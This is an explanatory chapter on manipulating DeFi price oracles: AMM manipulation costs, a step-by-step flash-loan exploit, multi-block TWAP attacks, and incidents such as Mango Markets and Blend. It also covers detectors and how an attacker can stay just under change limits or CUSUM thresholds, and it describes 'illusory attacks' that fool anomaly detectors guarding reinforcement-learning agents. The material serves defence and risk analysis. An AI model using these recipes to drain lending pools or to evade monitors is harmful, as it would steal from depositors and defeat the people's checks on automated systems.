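When someone adds a small amount of USDC, a, and takes out b tokens, the product becomes (x − b) × (y + a). For this to equal x × y, x × a must equal y × b, ignoring the term a × b, which is too small to matter. The price per token, a ÷ b, is therefore y ÷ x, which is one dollar in this pool.

To multiply the price by r, an attacker has to make y ÷ x r times larger while x × y stays the same. This happens when y grows by a factor of √r and x shrinks by the same factor, so

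USDC needed = y × (√r − 1)

Doubling the price takes about 414,000 USDC. The pool then holds 1,414,000 USDC and 707,000 tokens, and the attacker has the other 293,000 tokens, having paid an average of $1.41 each.

If the attacker sells the tokens back before anyone else trades, the pool returns the 414,000 USDC, less about $2,000 in fees at 0.3 percent per trade. If arbitrageurs sell to the pool first, the price returns to one dollar and the attacker's tokens are worth only $293,000, a loss of $121,000. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the general formula for this loss:

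loss = y × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

| Price multiplied by | USDC needed | Loss if others trade first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 49,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 414,000 | 121,000 |
| 10 | 2,162,000 | 1,479,000 |
| 100 | 9,000,000 | 8,100,000 |

These amounts are proportional to the pool's reserves, so doubling the price in a pool a hundredth of the size takes 4,140 USDC. Traders measure this as liquidity depth, the amount someone can buy or sell before the price moves by a given percentage.

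The example agent's owner can use the same arithmetic to calculate how easily someone could trigger the agent's rule to repay debt. The rule applies when ETH falls to $2,250. In the earlier pool of 1,000 ETH and 2.5 million stablecoins, selling about 54 ETH would push the price that low. An attacker would need about $135,000 of ETH and would lose only about $7,000 if arbitrageurs traded before the attacker could buy the ETH back.

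How much protection an oracle gets from reading several pools depends on their depth. Suppose a token trades in two pools with 1,000,000 USDC each and three with 10,000 each. An attacker can double the ordinary median of the five prices by moving the three small pools, which takes about 12,400 USDC. If the oracle weights each pool by its reserves, the attacker has to move one large pool and two small ones, which takes about 422,000. Müller and colleagues prove that no other weights make a median of separate pools more expensive to move. When arbitrageurs keep the pools' prices equal, the attacker has to move all five, at a cost that depends only on their total depth.

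The formulas assume that a pool spreads its reserves over every possible price. In newer designs, such as version 3 of the exchange Uniswap, people who supply tokens choose the price range in which to offer them. *Oracle Manipulation 101* explains that moving the price through a range where nobody has offered anything is practically free. A pool's total value can therefore be a misleading guide to the cost of moving its price. In 2023 Chaos Labs, a risk analysis firm, examined a pool that traded ETH against LOOKS, a small token. Exhausting the pool took about $173,000 in one direction and $7.4 million in the other.

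### Borrowing the money for one transaction

An attacker can borrow the 414,000 USDC through a flash loan, a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails, so the lender risks almost nothing.

Suppose a lending contract takes its price from the pool at that moment and lends up to 75 percent of the value of the collateral. An attacker who owns 400,000 tokens, worth $400,000, can do the following in one transaction:

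1. Take a flash loan of about 415,000 USDC and buy tokens from the pool until the price is $2.
2. Deposit the 400,000 tokens in the lending contract, which values them at $800,000, and borrow $600,000.
3. Sell the tokens from the first step back to the pool.
4. Repay the flash loan and keep the rest.

The attacker never repays the $600,000 and gives up collateral worth $400,000, for a profit of almost $200,000. Nobody can trade between the steps, so the attacker loses nothing to arbitrage.

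The first two attacks of this kind happened in February 2020. Hacking Distributed's *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reports that they returned more than 500,000 percent on the attackers' own money. The researchers calculated that one attacker, who made $350,000, could have made $829,500 by choosing better amounts.

The example agent would rarely see such a price itself, because a node normally reports the ledger's state at the end of a block, after the attacker has reversed the trade. The danger is that the contract holding the agent's collateral reads the price in the middle of the transaction.

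A large trade can also distort the value of a share in a pool. OtterSec's *The $200m bluff* describes a pool of 1,500 USDC and 10 SOL, a currency worth $150, with 10 shares. Each share gives its owner 150 USDC and one SOL, worth $300 in total. If someone buys 5 SOL for 1,500 USDC, each share represents 300 USDC and half a SOL, which an oracle would value at $375. With a purchase of 998,500 USDC, the figure is over $100,000. OtterSec found this weakness in an oracle that several lending services used, and warned them. The remedy uses the product k, which the trade doesn't change:

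fair value of a share = 2 × √(k × price of one token × price of the other) ÷ number of shares

In the example, k is 15,000 before and after each purchase, so the formula gives $300 every time. But the two prices must come from outside the pool.

### Averaging the price over time

A lending contract can replace the pool's current price with its average over the past half hour, called a time-weighted average price (TWAP). As *Ormer* (2024) explains, the contract that supplies the TWAP only has to store a running total of the prices at each block. The average is the difference between the latest total and the total at the start of the window, divided by the length of the window.

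A flash loan can't affect an average of prices recorded between blocks, because the borrower has to repay the loan before the block ends. An attacker therefore needs their own money and has to leave the false price in place long enough for the contract to record it.

A half-hour window on Ethereum covers 150 blocks. An attacker who changes the price in only one block must raise it to 151 times normal to double the ordinary (arithmetic) average, since (149 + 151) ÷ 150 = 2. In the pool of 1,000,000 USDC, this requires $11.3 million, of which arbitrageurs can take $10.4 million.

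The attacker could also push the price to $2 in every block, but would then lose $121,000 to arbitrageurs 150 times, or $18.2 million. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) likewise finds that distorting a single block costs less than the better-known attack over many blocks.

Version 3 of Uniswap uses a geometric average, which multiplies the 150 prices together and takes the 150th root. One extreme price has much less effect on it. To double it in one block, the attacker needs a price of 2 to the power 150, or about 1.4 followed by 45 places. If the attacker can hold the false price for more blocks, the difference between the two averages shrinks:

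| Blocks with the false price | Price needed, arithmetic | Price needed, geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 times normal | 2 to the power 150 |
| 10 | 16 times | 32,768 times |
| 30 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 75 | 3 times | 4 times |
| 150 | 2 times | 2 times |

In the last row, the average offers no more protection than the current price. If nobody trades against the attacker, a single purchase for 414,000 USDC doubles either average after half an hour.

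### How an attacker can hold a price

A validator who proposes two blocks in a row can move the price at the end of the first and move it back at the start of the second, before any arbitrageur can act. The attack would cost little more than trading fees. Ethereum selects its proposers several minutes in advance, so the validator knows when the opportunity will come. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) calculates that someone with 0.15 percent of all staked ETH, then worth about $35 million, would get two blocks in a row every 62 days on average.

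The attacker still needs enough money to move the price. In *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* (2022), Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, who worked for Uniswap's developer, estimated this amount for Uniswap's large pool of USDC and ETH in September 2022. Raising the half-hour geometric average by 20 percent would have taken about $710 billion if the false price lasted for one block, and $978 million if it lasted for two. At the pool's fee of 0.05 percent, the two trades in the two-block attack would cost only about $1 million in fees. The attack requires three blocks in a row, which a validator with 1 percent of all stake could expect about once every five months.

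Much of that protection came from small amounts of money offered at extreme prices. Adams and colleagues calculated that adding $1.24 million across a very wide price range would have raised the cost of the first attack by about $360 billion. They also suggested limiting how much the recorded price can change from one block to the next. If it could change by a factor of at most about 2.5, an attacker would have to hold a false price for at least 30 blocks to move the average by 20 percent.

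Thinly traded tokens are much cheaper to manipulate. Chaos Labs estimated the money an attacker would need to raise the half-hour price of LOOKS by 30 percent, using 144 blocks for the window:

| Blocks the attacker controls | Geometric average | Median of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7.67 million | Impossible |
| 73 | $4.17 million | $0.95 million |
| 100 | $1.88 million | $0.95 million |
| 144 | $0.95 million | $0.95 million |

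The $7.67 million would have bought every LOOKS token in the pool. The attacker could then have set any price, because no tokens were left in the pool to sell at a lower one. A number as large as 2 to the power 150 therefore gives little protection in a pool that can run out of tokens.

The median over time fully withstands a short attack but fails once the attacker holds just over half of the blocks. A critic replying to *Median prices as alternative to TWAP* objected that a long attack on the median costs half as much as one on an arithmetic average.

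Chaos Labs found almost no chance of one validator controlling even 15 blocks in a row on Ethereum. But an attacker may not need to control any blocks to hold the price of a small token such as LOOKS. According to the study, arbitrage bots are unlikely to keep stocks of LOOKS, and little of it was for sale anywhere else. On a rollup, the operator could also keep arbitrageurs out for as long as it liked.

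Euler, a lending service, switched several markets from average prices to Chainlink because of concern about consecutive blocks, according to *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*. That switch isn't always possible for the tokens that need it most. *ACon²* (2022) notes that Chainlink's node operators have little interest in minor coins. It gives the example of Inverse Finance, a lending service that lost money in 2022 after someone manipulated the price of such a coin, and attributes the loss mainly to an averaging window that was too short.

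### The delay in a real crash

A longer window is harder to manipulate but slower to show a real change. Suppose ETH falls from $2,500 to $1,900 in a moment and stays there. The example agent's true health factor drops at once from 1.33 to 1.01. With a half-hour arithmetic average, the agent would compute this instead:

| Minutes after the fall | Average price | Health factor the agent computes |
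|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,500 | 1.33 |
| 5 | $2,400 | 1.28 |
| 15 | $2,200 | 1.17 |
| 30 | $1,900 | 1.01 |

The factor takes twelve and a half minutes to fall below 1.2, and the agent starts to repay its debt only then. If the lending contract uses a price that responds faster and ETH falls another 2 percent during that time, liquidators can act before the agent does.

A lending contract that uses the average has the opposite problem. Suppose it lends up to 80 percent of the collateral's value. Five minutes after the fall, anyone can buy ETH for $1,900, deposit it at the average price of $2,400, borrow $1,920 and never repay. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say lenders should choose collateral whose price is unlikely to jump so far.

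The owner can shorten the delay for ETH by having the agent use current prices from very deep markets, where a false price is expensive to create. The agent can keep using long averages for thinly traded tokens, but their reliability still depends on the trading that takes place during the averaging period.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange on the Solana blockchain where users could also borrow against their profits. In 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, put $5 million into each of two accounts there. According to Chaos Labs, he used one account to sell the other a bet on 483 million units of Mango's token, MNGO, at about 3.8 cents each. He then drove the token's market price up to about 91 cents. This gave the buying account a paper profit of $421 million, and he borrowed $116 million against it, which emptied the exchange. MNGO fell to 2 cents afterwards.

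A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation, but a federal judge in New York overturned the verdict on 23 May 2025, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). The law firm WeirFoulds explains that the judge set aside two convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had not shown enough connection to New York. The judge acquitted him of the third charge, wire fraud, because he had made no false statement to Mango's automated software.

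The ruling did not make it lawful to manipulate prices. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's own rules allowed. Prosecutors have since appealed the acquittal, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* (2026).

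### The Blend loss on Stellar

Blend is a lending service on the Stellar blockchain where anyone can set up a separate lending pool and choose its collateral and oracle. A community organisation called YieldBlox DAO ran a pool that accepted USTRY, a token that represents US Treasury debt and was worth about $1.05. The pool took USTRY's price from Reflector, an oracle that averages trade prices on Stellar's built-in exchange over five minutes and gives larger trades more weight.

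Hardly anyone traded USTRY there. Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar* relays Reflector's account that the market maker, a trader who normally keeps offers to buy and sell open, had withdrawn them. Hourly trading had fallen below one dollar. Halborn adds that no trades took place in the 15 minutes before the attack.

Just after midnight UTC on 22 February 2026, the attacker bought the remaining ordinary offers and placed new ones at about a hundred times the price, according to BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026). A single trade at that level raised Reflector's price to $106.73. Weighting by volume made no difference because it was the only trade in the window.

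As a safeguard for the pool, the software that passed prices to Blend rejected any price that differed by more than 10 percent from the one in the previous window. *73% Quarantined*, a report by Blockaid, a security firm that helped trace the money, explains why this failed. Nobody else was trading in the market, so the attacker only had to wait a few minutes for the false price to last two windows in a row. When the software compared the second window's price with the first, it found no difference.

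Rekt's *Yieldblox* reports that the attacker deposited about 153,000 USTRY, worth roughly $160,000, and borrowed against it as if it were worth $16 million. The loans came to 61.2 million XLM (Stellar's own currency) and one million USDC. Blockaid gives the position's health factor as 1.0985 at the false price, compared with about 0.01 at the true price. Blockaid puts the loss at $10.2 million, while Inabinet, in *Lending Market 'Blend' Suffers $10M+ Exploit*, gives $10.8 million. The two may have used different prices for XLM, which fell sharply after the theft.

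Averaging the price over a longer period would not have been enough. If the false price had lasted ten minutes, a half-hour arithmetic average would have reached about $36 and a geometric average about $4.90, which is still more than four times the true price.

Stellar's main validators froze most of the stolen money, about 48 million XLM worth $7.3 million, by agreeing to reject transactions from the attacker's accounts. The attacker had already moved about $1.7 million in USDC to other blockchains. QuillAudits reports that Script3, which developed YieldBlox, said the pool's depositors would receive full compensation. An agent can't count on either outcome, because validators seldom intervene like this and nobody had to compensate the depositors.

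Reflector said it had "quoted correct prices" and blamed the lack of trading. The prices were correct in that somebody did trade USTRY at that price. BlockSec blamed YieldBlox DAO's choice of price source and found no fault in Blend's main contracts. Script3 said the attack was possible only because the offers had temporarily disappeared, and that it believed no other Blend pool was vulnerable in the same way.

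Checking a market once is also not enough, because a market maker can leave at any time. Once this one left, the pool was offering to lend more than $10 million against a token whose price cost almost nothing to move. The example agent's owner should have it regularly measure the market depth for every kind of collateral in its lending pool, and withdraw when that depth becomes small compared with what others can borrow. A lender can also check what the collateral would sell for, which in this case was about 1 percent of the price the lender used.

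### Whether attackers have moved on

*Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, October 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. Tim Hall and Remo Stieger searched 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and found 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, which took $1.211 billion in total. They sorted the attacks into 14 types, which fall into two groups: those that manipulate a price and those that exploit a flaw in a contract's logic.

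Logic flaws accounted for 28 percent of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55 percent after that. An owner should therefore not assume that a lending contract is safe just because its prices are sound. Hacken, a security company, points out that a flash loan is usually a quick source of money for exploiting a weakness, not the weakness itself.

The headline about attackers "ditching" oracle manipulation overstates these figures. Price manipulation, one of only two categories in the study, still caused 45 percent of the losses in the later period. The percentages also measure money rather than the number of attacks, so a few large thefts dominate them. Two attacks, for $197 million and $181 million, make up almost a third of all the losses. The share caused by logic flaws could have risen without any fall in losses from manipulated prices, if total losses grew.

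The study also covers only attacks that used flash loans, which caused 18 percent of the $6.568 billion that DeFi services lost to attacks in the same period. It leaves out thefts like the one from Mango Markets, where the attacker used $10 million of their own money. The Blend attacker couldn't have used a flash loan to hold the price of USTRY, because the false price had to last for several minutes.

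## Detecting anomalies in a feed

A price of $106.73 for a token that had been trading at about $1.05 looks wrong even to someone who knows nothing about its market. An agent can make the same judgement by comparing each report with the feed's past behaviour. The simplest tests take one line of arithmetic and can stop errors that get past both a signature check and a median. But an attacker who knows the rule can often keep a false price just within the limit, and a badly set limit can cause a loss even without an attacker.

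### Age limits and fixed bounds

An age limit rejects a report if

time now − time of the report > longest normal gap between reports + a margin for delays

The normal gap between updates depends on the feed. Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model* explains that Chainlink feeds publish a new price when the market has moved by more than a set percentage (the deviation threshold) or when a set time has passed since the last update (the heartbeat). If the threshold is 0.5 percent and the heartbeat is one hour, a price that is 50 minutes old is normal, and the agent might set its limit for a price's age at 65 minutes.

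The owner has to keep the limit up to date. Chainlink's *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (2026) announced lower values for nine feeds, including ETH. An agent with the old limit would have kept accepting prices that were overdue under the new settings. An agent that uses share price feeds also needs a calendar of market hours, because Chainlink recommends using those feeds only while their market is open.

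A limit on the age of reports catches a feed that has stopped sending them. It doesn't catch an exchange that keeps sending a frozen price with a new timestamp, and an attacker who controls a feed can do the same. The agent can also count how many reports in a row give exactly the same price, but the attacker can get around that by varying the price by a few cents.

Fixed bounds reject any price outside a plausible range, such as $500 to $10,000 for ETH. They catch misplaced decimal points and absurd values like the $2 billion token in the Hydration theft. The range must be wide because it has to suit months of prices, so an attacker who wants liquidators to seize the example agent's collateral can report $1,600 and stay within it.

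### Limits on change

A tighter rule compares each price with an earlier one:

|price ÷ last accepted price − 1| ≤ 2 percent

This catches sudden jumps, but an attacker who knows the limit can lower the price in steps of just under 2 percent. With one report a minute, the price takes about six minutes to reach $2,250, where the example agent starts to repay its debt, and about 15 to reach $1,875, where liquidation begins.

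The rule also depends on which earlier price the agent uses. If it uses the last price received, a false price passes the second time it appears, as happened in the Blend theft. If it uses the last price accepted, a real crash can make it reject every correct report from then on, for example if ETH falls 5 percent in a minute and stays there. One compromise is to widen the limit as time passes. Random price movements grow roughly with the square root of time, so a limit of 2 percent after one minute becomes 4 percent after four minutes and 6 percent after nine. An attacker can also wait for the limit to widen, but must keep the false price in place for longer.

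Another approach is to measure the distance from a moving baseline:

distance = |price − median of the last ten accepted prices| ÷ typical distance

Suppose that in a calm market ETH typically moves by about $2 a minute and is usually within about $4 of the median of the previous ten one-minute prices. The agent might reject any price more than five times that distance, or $20, from the median. This is much stricter than a 2 percent limit, which would be $50. But the median follows the price, lagging five and a half minutes behind during a steady slide, so an attacker can lower the price by about $3.60 a minute without reaching the limit.

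The statistician E. S. Page published a test for slow drift in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It adds up changes that look harmless one at a time:

new total = old total + fall since the last accepted price − allowance

One running total tracks falls and resets to zero whenever it would become negative. A second total tracks rises in the same way. With an allowance of $1, ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a steady slide accumulates and can trigger the alarm by pushing the total above $20.

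### One series through the tests

Suppose ETH's true price stays at $2,500, and the last ten accepted prices were all close to that. The agent applies a 90-second age limit, the bounds of $500 to $10,000, the 2 percent limit, the $20 baseline limit and the CUSUM test. It ignores rejected prices when updating its baseline and total.

| Minute | Report | Age | Bounds | Change | Baseline | CUSUM total |
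|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | $0 |
| 2 | $25 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | $0 |
| 3 | $2,440 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | $0 |
| 4 | $2,470 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | $0 |
| 5 | $2,500, four minutes old | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | $0 |
| 6 | $2,497 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | $2 |
| 7 | $2,494 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | $4 |
| 15 | $2,470 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | $20 |
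| 16 | $2,467 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | $22, alarm |

An attacker lowers the price by $3 a minute from minute 6. A price of $2,470, which failed in minute 4, passes in minute 15 because the baseline has moved down with the attack. Only the CUSUM test detects the drift, after the price has fallen by $33.

An attacker who knows the allowance can lower the price by $1 a minute instead. The total then stays at zero, and the price reaches $2,250 in a little over four hours. The test also can't distinguish a false slide from a real one, so it will raise an alarm whenever ETH falls steadily.

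The running total works better on the gap between the feed and a price from an independent market. A real fall moves both prices and leaves the gap small. If the attacker lowers the feed by $1 a minute while the other market stays still, the gap grows to $1, then $2, then $3. The total counts only the part of each gap above $1, and it passes $20 in the seventh minute, when the feed is off by only $7. The attacker can hold a $1 gap indefinitely but gains little from it. This protection fails if the attacker can also move the second price.

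### The LUNA price floor

The token LUNA was supposed to keep the stablecoin UST at one dollar, but both collapsed in May 2022. Chainlink's contract for LUNA accepted a new median price only if it lay between a minimum and a maximum. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* puts the minimum at $0.10. When LUNA fell below that, the contract rejected the correct prices and kept the last one it had accepted.

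Venus Protocol, a lending service, reported the next day that the feed had stopped at $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May. Venus noticed the discrepancy four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about $0.01, and paused its contracts at about 15:15. Before the pause, people had bought LUNA at the market price and borrowed against it at more than ten times that price.

The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) quotes Venus's first statement, which described two accounts that had deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million. The LUNA was worth $24.6 million at the frozen price, but only $2.3 million at $0.01. Venus later put the shortfall at about $14.2 million and listed three accounts, which helps explain why published figures differ.

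Blizz Finance, a smaller lender, lost everything in its pools. The Record reports a loss of more than $8.3 million, while DefiLlama's *LUNA Collapse in May 2022* reports $6 million. In a statement in crypto.news' *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco* (2022), Blizz said it couldn't pause in time because of its timelock, a compulsory delay before changes take effect. Timelocks also protect users by giving them time to react to a malicious change.

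Both lenders blamed Chainlink for pausing the feed. Chainlink replied that the contract had stopped automatically to protect against flash crashes and manipulation, and said it had reminded users to pause their own services. In older documentation, Chainlink warned developers that the bounds didn't prevent an application from reading the last answer, and advised setting an alert near the minimum. Rekt argued that Chainlink should have lowered the minimum once it was clear that LUNA would not recover, but also that lenders are responsible for understanding the feeds they use.

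Chainlink's *Data Feeds API Reference* now states that most feeds no longer use these bounds and tells developers to consider whether they need their own.

An age limit would not have helped until the heartbeat had passed. The deviation threshold allows a faster check, because a feed of this kind should go without an update only while the price has barely moved. If another market shows a 10 percent fall and the feed hasn't updated within a few minutes, something is probably broken. Venus planned a similar alarm for a feed that stops or differs too much from the market. A second feed would take over, or there would be a pause if no second feed existed.

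### Aave's price cap

Aave had a cap to guard against prices that were too high. It applied to wstETH, a token that represents staked ETH and the rewards it has earned. The exchange rate between wstETH and stETH, a simpler form of staked ETH, normally rises slowly. An attacker who inflated it could borrow against value that didn't exist. Aave therefore uses the live rate or the following cap, whichever is lower:

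cap = reference rate + permitted growth per second × seconds since the reference date

On 10 March 2026, new software run by Chaos Labs updated the reference for the first time. Aave's governance had authorised it about two hours earlier, according to *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a report by LlamaRisk, another risk firm that works for Aave.

Chaos Labs explains the error in *Post-Mortem*. The software tried to raise the stored reference rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the rate from seven days earlier, but a separate safeguard limited increases to 3 percent every three days, so the reference reached only 1.1919. The software still set the reference date to seven days earlier. A week of permitted growth from 1.1919 gave a cap of 1.1939, while the live rate was about 1.229, so Aave undervalued wstETH by about 2.85 percent.

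Borrowers who owed ETH against wstETH often kept very thin margins, because the two usually move together. The error exposed those with a health factor below about 1.03 to liquidation, and liquidators closed positions in 34 accounts. The example agent's position, with a health factor of 1.33, would have survived. LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations within about two minutes, covering $26.6 million of debt, although the wrong price lasted for more than four hours.

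Chaos Labs calculated that liquidators gained about 499 ETH, and LlamaRisk calculated that borrowers lost about $1.03 million, which is the same amount at that day's ETH price of about $2,063. Aave recovered about 141 ETH and promised to cover the rest of the borrowers' losses from its treasury.

In replies to questions under its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update but described the fault as a narrow edge case that could arise only because nobody had updated the reference for over a year. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) argues that the 3 percent limit was a known, fixed feature of the contract, and that a simulation would have exposed the error before anyone sent the update. The simulation only had to check whether the new cap was higher than the live rate. Chaos Labs said it would add such a check.

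It was more cautious about a suggestion to pause liquidations when the cap lowers a price sharply. The cap has to be below an inflated rate to reject it, so a cap below the live rate can mean that the system is working. An agent can't tell from the two numbers alone whether the live rate is too high or the cap is too low.

In both cases, the contract rejected the correct price, and the damage came from the price it used instead. Before setting a bound, an owner should therefore work out what value the agent will use when a correct price falls outside the bound, and what the agent will do with that value.

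### Why most alarms are false

A detector can have an impressive accuracy rate and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. A feed that reports once a minute produces 525,600 reports a year. If a test wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest reports, it raises about 526 false alarms. Suppose two attacks occur that year and the test has a 90 percent chance of catching each one. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

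1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 526) = 0.34 percent

or about one in 300. If the agent stopped for ten minutes after every alarm, it would be idle for about 88 hours a year. The owner would also have to look at ten alarms a week and would probably start to ignore them.

Catching more attacks hardly changes the precision. Even if a test caught both attacks, only about one in 264 of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 290,000.

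A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the agent stops only when two such tests both flag a report, they would catch 81 percent of attacks and raise a false alarm about once every two years, so about three-quarters of the alarms would be real. Two tests on the same feed won't do this well, because a volatile hour tends to set off both. The example agent is also most likely to need to repay debt during those hours, so stopping then is expensive. The second test should use different information, such as the price in another market.

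### Learned detectors

An owner can train a model on past data instead of choosing limits by hand. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary data reconstructs unusual inputs less accurately than ordinary ones, so a large reconstruction error can serve as an alarm. Caldarelli discusses autoencoders as a way to find anomalies in price feeds.

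A very simple autoencoder compresses prices from three exchanges into their average and reconstructs each price as that average. For prices of $2,500, $2,501 and $2,499, the squared errors add up to 2. If the third exchange reports $2,410 and the others $2,500, the average is $2,470 and the squared errors add up to 5,400, which sets off the alarm. But if an attacker makes all three report $2,410, the error is zero. Autoencoders used in practice learn more complicated patterns, but they can also miss a false input that fits those patterns.

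*BlockScan* (2024) applies the same principle to transactions. Its model learns from normal transactions, then predicts hidden parts of a new one. A large error suggests an attack. On data from Ethereum and Solana, it raised fewer false alarms than four alternatives, including GPT-4. The tool is open source, so an attacker can run it privately and adjust a transaction until it looks normal.

Most published detectors examine transactions or code, not streams of prices, so their results are only a rough guide to what an agent could expect. Zeng, Ye and Li (2026), in *Defending the Peg*, trained a neural network to spot attacks on stablecoins among pending transactions. The network takes less than 3 milliseconds per check. In a test on 100,000 simulated samples, 5 percent of which were attacks, it reached an accuracy of 96.61 percent and a recall (the share of attacks it caught) of 97.70 percent.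 These figures imply about 3,300 false alarms among the 95,000 honest samples, so roughly 40 percent of all alarms were false, and that share would be higher if attacks were rarer. At the same rate of false alarms per honest sample, a feed that reports once a minute would produce about 50 a day.

*Detecting Various DeFi Price Manipulations with LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes DeFiScope, which uses a language model to detect transactions that manipulate prices. It flagged 153 past transactions, 147 of them correctly (96 percent precision), including 81 attacks that nobody had reported. It raised no false alarms on 96,800 harmless transactions, but by a standard statistical rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 32,000, or 16 a year on the example feed. DeFiScope takes 2.5 seconds per transaction on average, which may be too slow to stop an attack that finishes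 within one transaction.

These two tests used simulated or past attacks, so they provide little evidence about new ones. *GenDetect* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It describes a tool that turns one known attack into a rule for finding imitations, and reports that over 69 percent of DeFi attacks closely resemble an earlier one. The tool's accuracy was 98 percent in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a dataset and tests on the rest. On a separate collection of attacks, with no further training, its accuracy fell to 76 percent, compared with 65 percent for an existing tool called Forta. Cross-validation probably overstates such a detector's accuracy, because an attack can be in the training data while its imitation is in the test data.

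GenDetect also found 56 previously unreported attacks and made 79 false alarms in a scan of 3 million transactions, or about one per 38,000. It can't recognise the first attack of a new kind, since it needs an example to learn from.

*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* reports an accuracy of 94.38 percent and a recall of 92.31 percent for a tool that searches a contract's code for flaws, such as a failure to validate prices. An owner could use the tool before depositing money in a lending contract, but not to check a feed.

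None of these figures reflects an attacker who studied the detector and changed tactics. Any detector should examine the reports the agent itself received, because the altered nodes in the KelpDAO theft gave correct answers to monitoring tools.

### False data that fits the equations

A detector cannot catch some kinds of manipulation, however well its owner tunes it. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved this in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) for a test that grid operators use to find faulty meters. Operators have more meters than quantities to estimate, so they can check whether the readings are consistent with each other.

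Prices offer a similar check. Suppose the example agent reads three reports: ETH at $2,500, Bitcoin at $100,000, and one ETH at 0.025 Bitcoin. The first divided by the second should equal the third. If an attacker changes only the first report, to $1,600, the reports no longer agree, because 1,600 ÷ 100,000 is 0.016, not 0.025. But if the attacker also changes the third report to 0.016, the reports agree again and the check misses the manipulation.

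The general proof is short. Let z be the list of readings, x the unknown quantities, H the table of numbers that relates them, and e the measurement errors:

z = Hx + e

The operator calculates x̂, the estimate of x that best fits the readings, and raises an alarm if the residual, the size of z − Hx̂, is above a threshold. Now an attacker chooses any error c and adds Hc to the readings. Since Hc is exactly what the readings would have gained if the true quantities had changed by c, the best estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

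(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. In the price example, taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the same proof applies.

The attacker has to know H and be able to alter the right meters. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 to change one chosen quantity by a specific amount. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that the configuration of a real grid is hard to obtain, and they studied a simplified, linear model. For prices, knowing H is not an obstacle, because everyone knows how exchange rates relate to each other.

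An attacker who can alter only one of the three price reports can't keep them consistent, but one who controls any two can. The proof therefore suggests that the owner should protect enough reports to determine every unknown price. Any two of the three are enough here, since the agent can calculate the remaining price from them. Adding more unprotected reports raises the number the attacker must change, but doesn't rule out a consistent set of false reports.

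### Illusory attacks

An attacker can also imitate how a feed normally behaves over time. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) defines an attack that does as much harm as possible while keeping the observations statistically close to what the agent expects. The paper measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In a perfect illusory attack the divergence is zero, so no test on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

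The simplest example has two possible situations, such as days when ETH falls (a third of all days) and days when it rises. If an attacker reports the opposite every day, the agent will notice that ETH now seems to fall on two-thirds of days. A careful attacker instead reports every fall as a rise and half of the rises as falls. The agent still sees falls on a third of days, although the report is wrong on two days out of three.

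Franzmeyer and colleagues then attacked agents in four simulated control tasks. The agents had a learned anomaly detector combined with a CUSUM test, which the researchers tuned to flag 3 percent of normal runs. In one task, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and can score up to 500 points. SA-MDP, an older attack method, is not designed to avoid detection.

| Attack | Runs flagged | Average score |
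|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 500 |
| SA-MDP | 100% | 9.3 |
| Illusory | 3.7% | 11.0 |
| Perfect illusory | 3.1% | 30.1 |

The illusory attack did almost as much damage as the older one, though in some tasks the older attack did considerably more. The detector flagged the illusory attack barely more often than it flagged normal runs. Ten volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks did no better than the detector. They called 34 percent of normal videos suspicious, 32 percent of those with illusory attacks, and more than 80 percent of those with older attacks.

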